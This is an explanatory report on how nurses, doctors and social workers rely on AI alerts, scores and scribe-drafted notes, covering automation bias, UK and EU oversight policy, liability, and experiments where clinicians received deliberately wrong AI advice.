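# How frontline staff use AI outputs in high-stakes work, and how organisational policy shapes that use

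## What staff do with an AI output, and who sets the rules

Hospitals, clinics and social care agencies now give their frontline staff outputs from artificial intelligence (AI) systems, such as a score for how likely an older person is to fall, an alert that a patient is getting worse, a box drawn round a shadow on an X-ray, a suggested dose, or a draft record of a home visit. Frontline staff are workers who deal directly with patients, families or service users and who make or prepare decisions about them. What they do with an AI output depends partly on their own judgement and partly on organisational policy, which here means everything decided above their level that governs use: written rules, the choice of tool, its settings, targets, training, and arrangements for who is accountable when something goes wrong.

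A nurse on a night shift has eight patients. Software in the hospital's record system combines each patient's pulse, blood pressure and blood results into a risk score, and one patient's score has just triggered an alert. He is sitting up and says he feels fine. The nurse can follow the alert and call a doctor. She can check it first by repeating the observations or finding the reading that raised the score. She can override it by recording a decision that departs from the recommendation, or she can ignore it. She can also work around it by entering observations late, if she knows that this delays the alert. If the system had given her a draft handover note instead, she could have edited it. Anyone who later studies the ward's computer records will easily find an override, but will have trouble telling an alert she checked and dismissed from one she never read.

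*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviews 140 studies and describes three broad ways of dividing the work. The AI may act as an assistant or second reader beside the clinician. It may sort the queue, so that urgent scans come up first or hard cases go to a specialist. Or it may propose an output that a person verifies, corrects and signs. AI scribes, which record a conversation and draft the note or report, work in this last way; the NHS calls them ambient voice technology. An arrangement has a human in the loop if a person must review an output before it takes effect. Of the 140 studies, 88 concerned diagnosis, mostly from images and similar material, and only 11 concerned administration and documentation, so there is far less evidence on AI-drafted notes than on AI-marked scans.

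Staff sometimes use AI tools that their employer has not authorised, which is called unapproved use or shadow AI. At other times, the output of an authorised tool never reaches them. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) cites a service where clinicians rarely saw the medical histories that a tool had generated, because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them.

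### Errors of commission and omission

The terms for misjudged use of automated outputs come largely from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues studied pilots of computerised "glass cockpit" aircraft in simulated flights. They used the term automation bias for the errors people make when automated cues replace "vigilant information seeking and processing". People showing this bias give a machine's output too much weight, so they discount contrary evidence or never look for it.

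Over-reliance on AI outputs produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on an output that is wrong, as when a patient gets antibiotics for an infection he does not have because a nurse followed an alert that his chart contradicts. An omission error is missing something because the AI did not flag it, as when no alert appears and a nurse walks past a patient who is grey and sweating.

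People also under-rely on AI, rejecting or ignoring outputs that are correct. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) uses the older terms "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance. Its example of misuse is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned; the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Its example of disuse is paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong.

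Lee and See also separate trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a behaviour. The distinction matters because staff don't always act according to their trust. A nurse may trust an alert but have no time to act on it, or distrust it but call the doctor because the protocol requires it. A questionnaire about trust would wrongly predict what she does in both cases.

Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that the word "over-reliance" can mislead people about the causes of an error, and so about how to fix it. When an error is described as over-reliance, organisations tend to respond with training or a new procedure, neither of which deals with every cause.

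When an AI gives no alert, its output is in effect "nothing to report", and a worker who does nothing has followed that output.

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Worker follows** | Appropriate reliance | Commission error, or omission error if the AI failed to flag something |
| **Worker departs** | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance, though the worker's own answer may also be wrong |

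When deciding whether to follow an AI output, the worker does not know if it is correct. A manager cannot tell from the override rate either, because it measures only how often staff reject outputs. A rate of 60% could mean that staff are stubborn or that the tool is poor.

### The arithmetic of a team

Putting numbers on the columns gives a simple formula. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases in which it is right. Then:

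team accuracy = *a* × P(final answer right, given AI right) + (1 − *a*) × P(final answer right, given AI wrong)

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases. The worker reaches the right answer 95% of the time when the AI is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. Together they are right in 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.855 + 0.040 = 0.895, or 89.5% of cases. If the worker alone is right in 80% of cases, the tool has helped her considerably, but the pair still do slightly worse than the AI alone, at 90%.

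Counting cases makes the reason plain. In 1,000 cases the AI is right in 900, and the worker spoils 45 of those by departing from a correct output. It is wrong in 100, and she rescues 40. She would have to rescue 45 to break even with the machine. A human in the loop therefore raises accuracy above the AI's own only if rescues outnumber spoiled answers, and the more accurate the AI, the fewer chances for rescue there are. (Accuracy also treats all mistakes as equal. A ward would happily trade several needless calls to a doctor for one missed collapse.)

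The same figures hide a more serious problem, which is that the tool can make decisions worse for some patients. Suppose the worker, unaided, would have scored 80% on every sort of case, including the 100 that the AI gets wrong. She would have got 80 of those 100 right, but with the tool she gets only 40. Forty patients have a worse decision because of the tool, even though the overall average rises by nearly ten points. The assumption is generous to the worker, since cases the AI gets wrong are often hard for people too, but some loss of this kind is possible whenever the overall score improves.

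Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes a laboratory experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aided students knew that the aid could fail and that their gauges were always accurate. They responded correctly to an average of 88.67 out of 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the students without the aid. The gain came from the 88 events on which the aid was right. The aid gave no prompt for six other events, and the aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for the unaided students. For the remaining six, the aid gave a wrong instruction, which the aided students followed an average of 3.92 times even though the correct reading was on the same screen. The participants were students, so only experiments on clinicians can establish how large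 the effect is in clinical work.

In medicine, too, people working with an AI can score below the AI alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) identified only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning. In that trial, the language model GPT-4 scored 92% alone, physicians with access to it scored 76%, and physicians without it scored 74%. The trial used written cases and a model that is now old, so the exact scores deserve little weight. Broader evidence supports the general pattern. Strong and colleagues cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but full complementarity, where the team outperforms either member alone, was uncommon.

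### The layers above the worker

By the time the alert reaches the nurse, other people have settled much of what she can do with it.

Legislators decide what makers must build into an AI system. The European Union, for example, required that people be able to monitor high-risk systems and intervene. Professional regulators decide what a registered nurse or social worker must answer for. Within these rules, the organisation's board decides whether to use AI, for what purpose, and which executive is responsible for the risk.

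When an organisation buys a tool, it also settles what the tool will predict. Reinmund and colleagues found that this target often reflects managers' priorities, such as long-term savings, rather than the decision frontline staff face. In child welfare, for instance, a case worker may need to know whether a child is safe tonight, while the tool estimates the long-term risk that the family will come back to the agency's attention. A worker who sets such a score aside may be correctly answering a different question.

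Local settings, such as the alert threshold, matter just as much. In an invented but plausible example, 20 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate. At a low threshold, the system catches 16 of the 20 but also flags 98 patients who are fine, so about one alert in seven is true. At a higher threshold, it catches only 10 and wrongly flags 20, so one alert in three is true. Whoever sets the threshold is trading missed patients against false alarms, and strongly influences whether nurses keep reading the alerts. Changing the threshold also cannot make a weak model better at distinguishing patients who are at risk from those who are not. Sánchez reports that a deployed sepsis model had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. This is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it, and guessing would give 0.5.

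Supervisors are the rule-setters closest to frontline staff. They assign the caseload, and may or may not enforce the target or ask for an explanation each time someone overrides the AI output.

Parasuraman and Riley called it automation "abuse" when designers automate a function, and managers introduce it, without due regard for the effect on human performance. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse by staff, so an error at the bedside may result partly from a purchasing decision.

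### Why rules and practice part company

Still, staff do not always do what those in the layers above them intend. Three ideas from the study of organisations explain why, and they differ on the cause.

In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) looked at teachers, police officers, welfare workers and others who deliver public services face to face. He argued that their decisions, their routines and the ways they invent to cope with pressure effectively become the policy. This happens because workers have discretion, meaning room to decide a case by their own judgement. Managers cannot easily remove it, because the situations are too complicated for a set of instructions and because the public wants a response to the particular person as well as equal treatment. Adding rules may even increase discretion, because workers have to choose which to apply when rules are numerous and contradictory.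 Workers' priorities also differ from those of their managers, who want results, while workers need to get through more cases than they have time for.

A workaround can reflect a clinical judgement that the official categories don't allow for. Lipsky gives an example from the hospitals of the US Veterans Administration, which for years could not treat outpatients unless they were awaiting admission. Doctors put many patients on the pre-admission list, but few were ever admitted. Lipsky inferred that the doctors were listing people for admission in order to treat them as outpatients. When the rules changed to allow outpatient care, the pre-admission list at one hospital fell from 122 patients to 73 within five months, and 51 patients moved directly to the new programme.

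*Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky gives too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own and shape the discretion of the staff below them. This objection is strong in the case of AI, because whoever sets the threshold for an alert affects all the alerts that nurses then decide on one at a time.

In their 1977 article *Institutionalized Organizations*, Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations adopt formal structures partly because outsiders expect them, and gain legitimacy and resources by doing so. No-smoking signs, for example, protect a firm from a charge of negligence even if nobody enforces the ban. Because general rules often fit particular cases badly, organisations let daily work diverge from the formal structure, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. A rule that a clinician must review every AI output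 could similarly satisfy an inspector even when the rota leaves no time for the review.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a later review of this research, adds a gap between means and ends, in which people carry out a practice faithfully but it fails to achieve its purpose. It is hard to tell from results alone whether people failed to carry out a practice or the practice itself failed, as a second experiment in Skitka's report illustrates. Participants told that they *must* verify the aid's directives followed an average of 3.31 of six wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for those told only that they could, a difference too small to be reliable. Those told to verify may have skipped the check or done it badly.

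Safety science distinguishes work as imagined, the task as designers, managers and rule-writers picture it, from work as done, the task as staff carry it out with the time, colleagues and equipment they have. A rule-writer may picture a nurse reading an alert, assessing the patient and acting, when in practice the alert appears on a terminal at the far end of the ward while she is helping someone to the toilet. This gap can arise without anyone being lazy or insincere. Reinmund and colleagues, who spent more than 100 hours observing an English organisation as it introduced a tool for preventing falls, describe a gap of this sort. People there tried to choose which services to offer based on the factors that weighed most in a prediction, but found that no service could change those factors. Elsewhere, practitioners set outputs aside in favour of things they could see but that were not available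 to the model.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A ward where nurses ignore alerts might need fewer patients per nurse, an honest review of whether anyone ever expected the rule to work, or a terminal in a different place.

Policy documents show what organisations require. Experiments can isolate the cause of an error because the researchers know the right answer, and live trials can measure whether a tool changes care. All three may differ from what happens on an ordinary shift. Service records count what staff did on such shifts but seldom include their reasons. Fieldwork can uncover those reasons at a handful of sites, while surveys reach many more people but rely on self-reports. Official investigations and lawsuits reconstruct particular failures in unusual detail, but they do not show how common those failures are.

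## What written policies ask of staff

English social workers have no statutory guidance on AI. Sutton Council tells its staff this in *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care*, and relies instead on the professional standard that holds every registered social worker accountable for their own practice. The Department for Education published national guidance, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026, but it is also non-statutory. The department wrote it with the Department of Health and Social Care, mainly for councils, and published a quick guide for practitioners alongside it.

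The two departments' AI guidance covers governance, accountability, data protection and professional oversight. In the Department of Health and Social Care's press release, *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026), Isabelle Trowler, chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that "organisations must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". Ministers mostly promoted the time AI could save. In a pilot at Swindon Borough Council, administrative time fell by 63%. The time needed to write up a Care Act assessment, which establishes what support an adult needs, fell from 4 hours to 1.5, and the assessment conversation went from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes. The shorter conversation seems at odds with ministers' aim of giving staff more time with people. The department also did not say how much of the 1.5-hour write-up social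 workers spend checking the draft.

In September, the Department of Health and Social Care issued separate guidance for care homes and home care agencies, *Using AI in adult social care* (2026). If a provider uses AI to write a care plan, a member of care staff must review the plan for accuracy. The department concedes there is little evidence so far that generative AI can produce a truly personal plan, so the reviewer presumably also has to judge whether the plan suits the resident.

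A review rule works for a document, which someone can read before it takes effect. It is much harder to apply to the acoustic sensors that the department also describes, which listen for disturbances at night so that staff need to check on sleeping residents less often. If a sensor misses a fall, there is no output to review, and the home may have stopped making the visit in which staff would have found the resident.

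The Scottish Social Services Council (SSSC), which registers care workers in Scotland, places more responsibility on the individual. Its leaflet *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026) tells workers, "AI is not responsible for your actions and decisions, you are." They must check recommendations before acting on them, challenge biased ones, and report inaccuracies to a manager straight away. Other public services use similar wording. The *Artificial intelligence security policy* of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs the benefits system, requires staff to check AI output for misinformation and bias, but only "to the best of their ability".

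Professional regulators have not yet agreed a common position on AI. In September 2026 the Professional Standards Authority (PSA), which oversees them, published a *Joint Statement of Intent* with 10 regulators and 28 voluntary registers, setting out plans for shared principles on the safe and ethical use of AI. Until those principles exist, a nurse who faces a complaint about an AI-drafted note must answer it under her regulator's ordinary code. Care leaders also lack clarity about the rules on AI governance (Lepone, 2026, *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds*).

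### The rules for AI scribes

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* asks clinicians to check that their organisation has approved a scribe before they use it. They should tell the patient at the start of the session that they are using it, and take their own notes if the patient objects. They do not need explicit consent, because NHS England treats consent as implied when the recording serves the patient's own care, whereas the SSSC tells Scottish care workers to get consent. Clinicians may also decide that a conversation is too sensitive to record.

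After each conversation, the staff member checks the AI scribe's note "within a timeframe that allows for a meaningful review" and corrects any mistakes before the text enters the record. If the scribe has also translated the conversation, someone who knows the language may need to confirm the translation. The staff member is accountable for the accuracy of everything that goes into the record.

Once the clinician has signed off the summary, the organisation can delete the recording and transcript, unless it needs them to monitor the tool. Deletion protects the patient's privacy, but it also destroys the only independent record of what the clinician and patient said. An auditor then has nothing to compare a plausible note with. NHS England also suggests that employers use audits to make sure staff are checking the summaries, and to do this properly, employers have to keep some of the recordings.

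NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* also requires suppliers to document the product's clinical safety, build in safeguards against use beyond its stated purpose, and show evidence of real benefit in the kind of NHS setting where they propose to sell it. NHS England lists suppliers on a national registry but does not endorse them. Suppliers certify themselves, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their paperwork is complete.

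### Which scribes count as medical devices

How much a supplier must prove depends heavily on whether its scribe is legally a medical device. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (29 July 2026), the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said this depends on the product's intended purpose, which it judges from the instructions, labelling and marketing. A scribe meant for diagnosis, monitoring or treatment is a device, but one meant for paperwork is not, even if doctors use it in a clinic all day. The agency gave nine examples, condensed here.

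| What the manufacturer intends the scribe to do | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Transcribe or summarise a consultation for the clinician to review | No |
| Sort what the patient and clinician said into lists, or suggest codes for conditions they named aloud | No |
| Draft a letter or discharge summary from the conversation and the existing record | No |
| Summarise, with optional "insights" that suggest diagnoses or treatments | Yes, despite any disclaimer |
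| Only summarise, but with marketing that claims it guides diagnosis and improves outcomes | Yes |
| Draft a report and suggest diagnoses for the clinician to review | Yes |
| Save the note and order follow-up tests without a clinician's confirmation | Yes |

Two products with identical software can therefore be classified differently because one company's brochure claims more. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) objected to this and complained that the decision leaves individual clinicians and trusts with a burden that a device framework would have shared. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at a ruling that relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. The trade association techUK, in *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), welcomed the clarity.

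The college's complaint about burden has a basis in device regulation. Manufacturers of medical devices are legally required to keep monitoring them after sale, and they also need a certificate from an outside body for any device above the lowest risk class. If a summarising scribe is not a medical device, its manufacturer does not have these duties. The NHS's own clinical safety standards still apply, as they do to every digital product the service uses, but the hospital and the person signing the note have to do more of the work of finding errors.

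The ruling also reversed earlier advice. NHS England's guidance, as of April 2026, had told buyers that a scribe using generative AI to summarise would probably qualify as a device, and its registry required at least the lowest class of device registration. Few products seem to have met that standard. In November 2025 the review *Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* found 118 scribes on the market, of which nine claimed to be registered in the lowest class. The reviewers could confirm only six of the nine on the MHRA's register. Perhaps the regulator was adjusting the rules to fit a market that had largely ignored them. Eight days after the MHRA published its guidance, England's health safety investigators opened an inquiry into scribes in hospitals, as Bird & Bird noted in *AI Scribes in the NHS* (2026).

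### Who pays, and who answers

Suppose an AI scribe leaves a penicillin allergy out of a clinic letter. The consultant signs the letter, another doctor relies on it, and the patient has a severe reaction to penicillin.

The patient will almost certainly sue the hospital trust. NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, expects far more claims against the treating organisation than against developers. It confirms that its existing schemes cover care involving AI, so the consultant does not pay the damages. The trust can try to recover the money from the supplier, but its chances depend largely on the contract it signed, and it may be unable to recover anything if it agreed to carry the risk itself. Product liability law offers limited help because it may not cover harm that takes years to appear, as harm from a missed cancer might.

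Whether the trust is liable depends on the ordinary test of negligence, set by two court cases, *Bolam* and *Bolitho*. Roughly, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of fellow professionals would have accepted what she did, provided their opinion stands up to logical scrutiny. No court has yet settled how this applies to AI. NHS Resolution expects argument over whether the clinician relied on the AI appropriately or failed to apply her own judgement, whether she used it in line with training and guidance, and whether anyone disregarded its known limitations. It tells clinicians always to check an AI result before basing a clinical decision on it. The consultant who signed without reading would have trouble showing appropriate reliance on the AI, and the trust would have trouble showing that it had not disregarded a known limitation if other staff had already reported missing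 allergies.

Unapproved use does not cancel the cover. If the consultant had used a scribe on her own phone, the scheme would still pay, so long as she was treating NHS patients as part of her job. This removes one deterrent to shadow AI, but withdrawing cover would leave an injured patient without compensation because a doctor broke a rule the patient knew nothing about. The schemes will not fund the defence of someone facing criminal charges of gross negligence after wilfully departing from procedure.

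Under this arrangement, the organisation pays the claim, but the consultant may still face a disciplinary hearing, a referral to her regulator and a long wait for the outcome. The NHS schemes do not generally cover council social work, so a council has to rely on its own insurance for a claim about an AI-drafted assessment.

### What a board has to arrange

In July 2026, NHS England and the MHRA wrote jointly to the chief executives of NHS trusts about AI scribes. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), asks boards to check that users review and approve anything a scribe produces before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards should also check that staff are trained in what the tool can and cannot do, that lines of accountability are clear, and that someone is considering the risk of automation bias. Contracts should let the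 organisation audit the supplier and deal with new risks whenever the supplier updates the underlying model.

NHS England wants each organisation that uses an AI scribe to name a clinical safety officer, who identifies hazards, such as an allergy missing from the notes, and logs them with the measures taken against each. The organisation should complete a data protection assessment, check for itself whether the supplier has classified the product properly, and limit any pilot to four months. After launch, it should audit the notes and collect performance data independently of the manufacturer. It should also confirm that the scribe works with different accents, because otherwise some patients' records will contain more errors than others'.

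The Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects health and adult social care in England, does not approve particular technologies. Its inspectors may look at whether a provider has trained its staff and has a way of reporting problems. CQC's *Artificial intelligence in health and social care* sets out principles that include supporting human decisions rather than replacing them, fairness, and clear ways to deal with harm. The risks of AI that CQC lists include staff who lack the confidence or training to check outputs, and the extra workload that human oversight creates.

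A council has fewer instructions to work from, but the November guidance points it towards similar arrangements for governance, named responsibility, data protection and support for practitioners. Some councils have already made promises to the public. Stockport Council, in *AI and automated tools*, tells residents that whenever automation contributes to a decision, an authorised officer will verify the information and make the final decision. To keep that promise, the council must decide who is authorised, what they check the information against and how long they have to check it.

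These arrangements may change. The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to review the existing rules, and in 2026 the government accepted all 44 of its recommendations. The July letter described the guidance on scribes as an example of the clear, risk-proportionate approach that the commission had called for. The recommendations will change the duties of ward staff only if a regulator, an employer or Parliament turns them into rules.

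### The European Union and the United States

The EU's AI Act goes further than English guidance in one respect, because it sets legal standards for the people who oversee an AI system. Article 14 requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that these people can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months if it controls them.

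Authority and support are the important additions. A hospital that told a junior nurse to review sepsis alerts, but disciplined her for overriding them, would struggle to show that it had given her either. Many systems fall outside these articles, which apply only to high-risk AI. That category includes many AI medical devices and systems for triaging emergency patients, but probably not a scribe that only transcribes. As passed in 2024, the Act applied both articles to its list of high-risk uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI inside regulated products such as medical devices a year later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

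In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies. The two bodies ask hospitals to set up governance, protect data, tell patients about AI where appropriate, assess risk and bias, train staff, and continue to monitor tools after installing them. They also encourage hospitals to report safety events confidentially, so that hospitals can learn from each other's near misses. Their guidance focuses less on the individual user's duty than the English documents do, and more on what the organisation should know about its tools.

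### Whether people can do the checking

Nearly all of these texts rely on a competent person to check each output and correct any errors. The care worker reads the plan, the consultant reads the letter, and the authorised officer checks the information. A mediocre tool does little damage if that person reliably catches errors, but otherwise much of the protection is missing in practice.

Ben Green criticised this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies from around the world that called for people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted decisions made solely by machine. Others stressed that officials must keep their discretion to override the algorithm, and the most demanding required human involvement to be "meaningful", for instance by giving officials explanations or training.

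He first objected that people mostly cannot do what the policies ask. Drawing on existing research, he argued that people defer to algorithms that are wrong, override ones that are right, and are poor at telling the two apart. Explanations and warnings have not reliably corrected this. Skitka's second experiment is consistent with his objection, since ordering participants to verify the aid's instructions made little difference.

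The second objection is that the policies serve the organisations that adopt them. Promising human oversight makes it easier to introduce a tool that would otherwise look too unreliable or controversial, because a human supposedly stands between the tool and the public. When harm follows, the vendor and the agency can blame the official who approved the output, even though that official had the least say over the purchase, the settings and the caseload. Green concluded that requiring oversight can leave the public worse protected than admitting that nobody can supervise the tool.

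English policy on scribes gives his argument some support. All the MHRA's examples of scribes that are not devices include clinician review, although intended purpose legally decides whether a scribe is a device. The agency also tells manufacturers to design hazards out before resorting to warnings, which it describes as the weakest way to reduce risk. An instruction to staff to check every note is very close to a warning. By the same reasoning, employers would choose a better tool and arrange the work so that errors are easier to see before relying on that instruction.

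Staff may also lack the time to check outputs as policy requires. NHS England hopes that AI scribes will create room for additional appointments, and it makes users responsible for reviewing every output. Suppose a scribe saves a doctor four minutes of writing for each of 12 patients, or 48 minutes over a clinic. If careful checking takes two minutes a note, the real saving is 24 minutes. Without breaking a rule or telling the doctor to skip the review, a manager could fill the 48 minutes with two more 20-minute appointments, leaving eight minutes to check 14 notes, or about 34 seconds each.

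### Replies to Green, and what a stronger check would need

The critique does not apply equally to every AI output. Green was chiefly concerned with algorithms that advise on decisions about people, such as risk scores, which a nurse usually cannot recalculate. A doctor reviewing an AI scribe's summary was in the room, so she can recognise a symptom the patient never mentioned, at least if she reads the note soon afterwards. Missing details are harder to notice because nothing on the page reminds her of them. Fieldwork is needed to establish how social workers actually check such drafts, but policies should address whether a reviewer has independent knowledge of the case, and most do not.

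Catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles that lawmakers may want a human to play, including treating the affected person with dignity and taking responsibility for the outcome. A family whose child is the subject of a protection inquiry may reasonably want a social worker to make the decision and explain it, even if she is no more accurate than the software. This is a good reason to keep her, but it doesn't show that she makes a poor tool safe. A council that wants her for the family's sake still needs another way to find errors.

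On blame, the English position is more mixed than Green's account would suggest. A trust cannot escape a negligence claim by blaming the consultant, because the trust pays. NHS England warns that liability may default to the trust when no other party can be held liable, since the trust cannot delegate its duty to the patient. The trust therefore has a financial reason to care whether review works. Professional accountability, however, places responsibility on the individual worker, and the SSSC's sentence about responsibility makes no allowance for a worker with only 34 seconds. Responsibility is even less clear in social work, where *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reported that practitioners varied widely in their understanding of who was responsible for oversight.

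Green proposed moving the burden of proof to the institution, rather than taking people out of the loop and letting the software decide. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it should justify using one for that decision at all and produce evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the case and approve or reject it. The CQC's definition of human oversight goes slightly in this direction, because it includes continuous monitoring and evaluation of outputs and processes, which is a job for an organisation. But it does not include a requirement to prove in advance that reviewers can do their part.

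Such proof would not be hard to collect for an AI scribe. A hospital could put 50 known errors into practice notes, give them to clinicians under normal time pressure and count how many they find. Finding 35 would mean they catch 70%. At that rate, if one in ten real drafts contained a serious error, about three in every hundred signed notes would still contain one. The board could then decide whether that is tolerable, or compare it with the error rate in notes that clinicians write themselves.

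Reviewers would also need protected time, access to the recording or other source material, and permission to reject an output without having to justify each rejection. A separate audit has to be large enough to find the errors they miss. If auditors compare 100 signed notes with their recordings and find no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. In a trust that produces 10,000 notes a month, that is up to 300 patients with a seriously wrong record. Finding no serious errors in 1,000 notes would lower the upper limit to about 0.3%, or 30 patients, but auditors could only check those notes if the trust had kept the recordings.

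## Experiments in which the AI is wrong

Researchers running an experiment know where the errors are because they put them there, whereas an auditor has to search real records for them. In the standard design, clinicians judge a set of cases with help from an AI, or from something the researchers present as an AI. The researchers already have an agreed right answer to each case, and they make the AI's advice wrong in some of them. They then compare how often the clinicians are right when the advice is right and when it is wrong.

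That comparison can mislead, because clinicians might have got the same cases wrong without any advice. Stronger designs also collect answers given without the AI, either from a separate group or from the same people before they see the advice. If the same people answer twice, researchers can also count how often those who were wrong at first switched to correct advice, and how often those who were right at first kept their answer when the advice was wrong. With perfectly appropriate reliance, both figures would be 100%.

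### Radiologists and a made-up AI

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of breast images that helps doctors decide what to do next. They believed an AI was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

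| Radiologists' experience | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was right, the three groups did almost equally well, so a manager who checked their work only in those cases would not have seen that the least experienced readers depended on the tool more than the most experienced ones. The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which in a clinic could lead to unnecessary tests. The very experienced group had only five people, who averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

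The radiologists never read the images without the AI, a limitation the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. They may therefore have misread some of the 12 mammograms because the images were hard, rather than because the AI was wrong. Any study that identifies automation bias by matching participants' answers to the AI's has a similar problem. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with trainee doctors, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's incorrect suggestion, though a trainee could have made the same mistake alone.

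In a Swedish experiment, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues showed 259 primary care doctors and medical students 21 photographs of children's eardrums and asked whether each ear was normal, acutely infected or had fluid behind the drum (*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, 2025). Participants first judged the images without AI, then saw them again in a new order with diagnostic probabilities from a fictitious AI that was wrong on three of them. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%.

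The effect of wrong advice looks much smaller when participants' accuracy before the advice is also measured. With the AI, participants were right on 83% of the images where its advice was correct and 25% of the three where it was wrong, a gap of 58 points. But there was already a gap of 26 points before they saw any advice, because those three images were harder. The wrong advice lowered their accuracy on these images by 16 points. Some of that drop may be ordinary inconsistency, since even when the AI agreed with a participant's correct answer, the participant changed to a wrong one 9% of the time. The falls among the radiologists therefore probably overstate the harm done by the suggestions, although hard cases alone are unlikely to explain a fall to 20%.

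These experiments mostly produce commission errors. For omission errors, Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39%. The readers seem to have taken an unmarked image as reassurance, although the study had only 10 readers and deliberately included an unusual number of AI errors.

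### A trial with doctors trained in AI

Employers and regulators often respond to automation bias by asking for training. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

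Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual reference sources. The researchers randomly assigned 22 doctors to receive unaltered recommendations and 22 to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three doctors who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

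Doctors given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The first group's leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

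These averages appear to cover all six cases, but three of them had sound advice in both groups. If the groups did equally well on those three, the doctors given wrong advice must have scored about 62% on the other three. That would be roughly 23 points below the other group, twice the difference between the overall averages.

These doctors were still vulnerable to serious errors after 20 hours of training. As Sánchez points out, the trial cannot show whether the training helped, because everyone had received it. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, added a nudge for 72 doctors with similar training.

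Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information would have this effect. A doctor who reads a misleading referral letter may also diagnose less accurately, but that isn't automation bias. If they are right, the trial showed that bad advice does harm, but not that doctors gave it extra weight because it came from a machine.

Giving another control group the same wrong text about the same cases, but naming a human consultant as its author, would separate the two explanations. If this group did just as badly as the doctors who thought the text came from ChatGPT, the cause would be wrong information in general. If it did better, the difference would measure the extra deference that doctors give to a machine. A group given no advice would show how hard the cases were.

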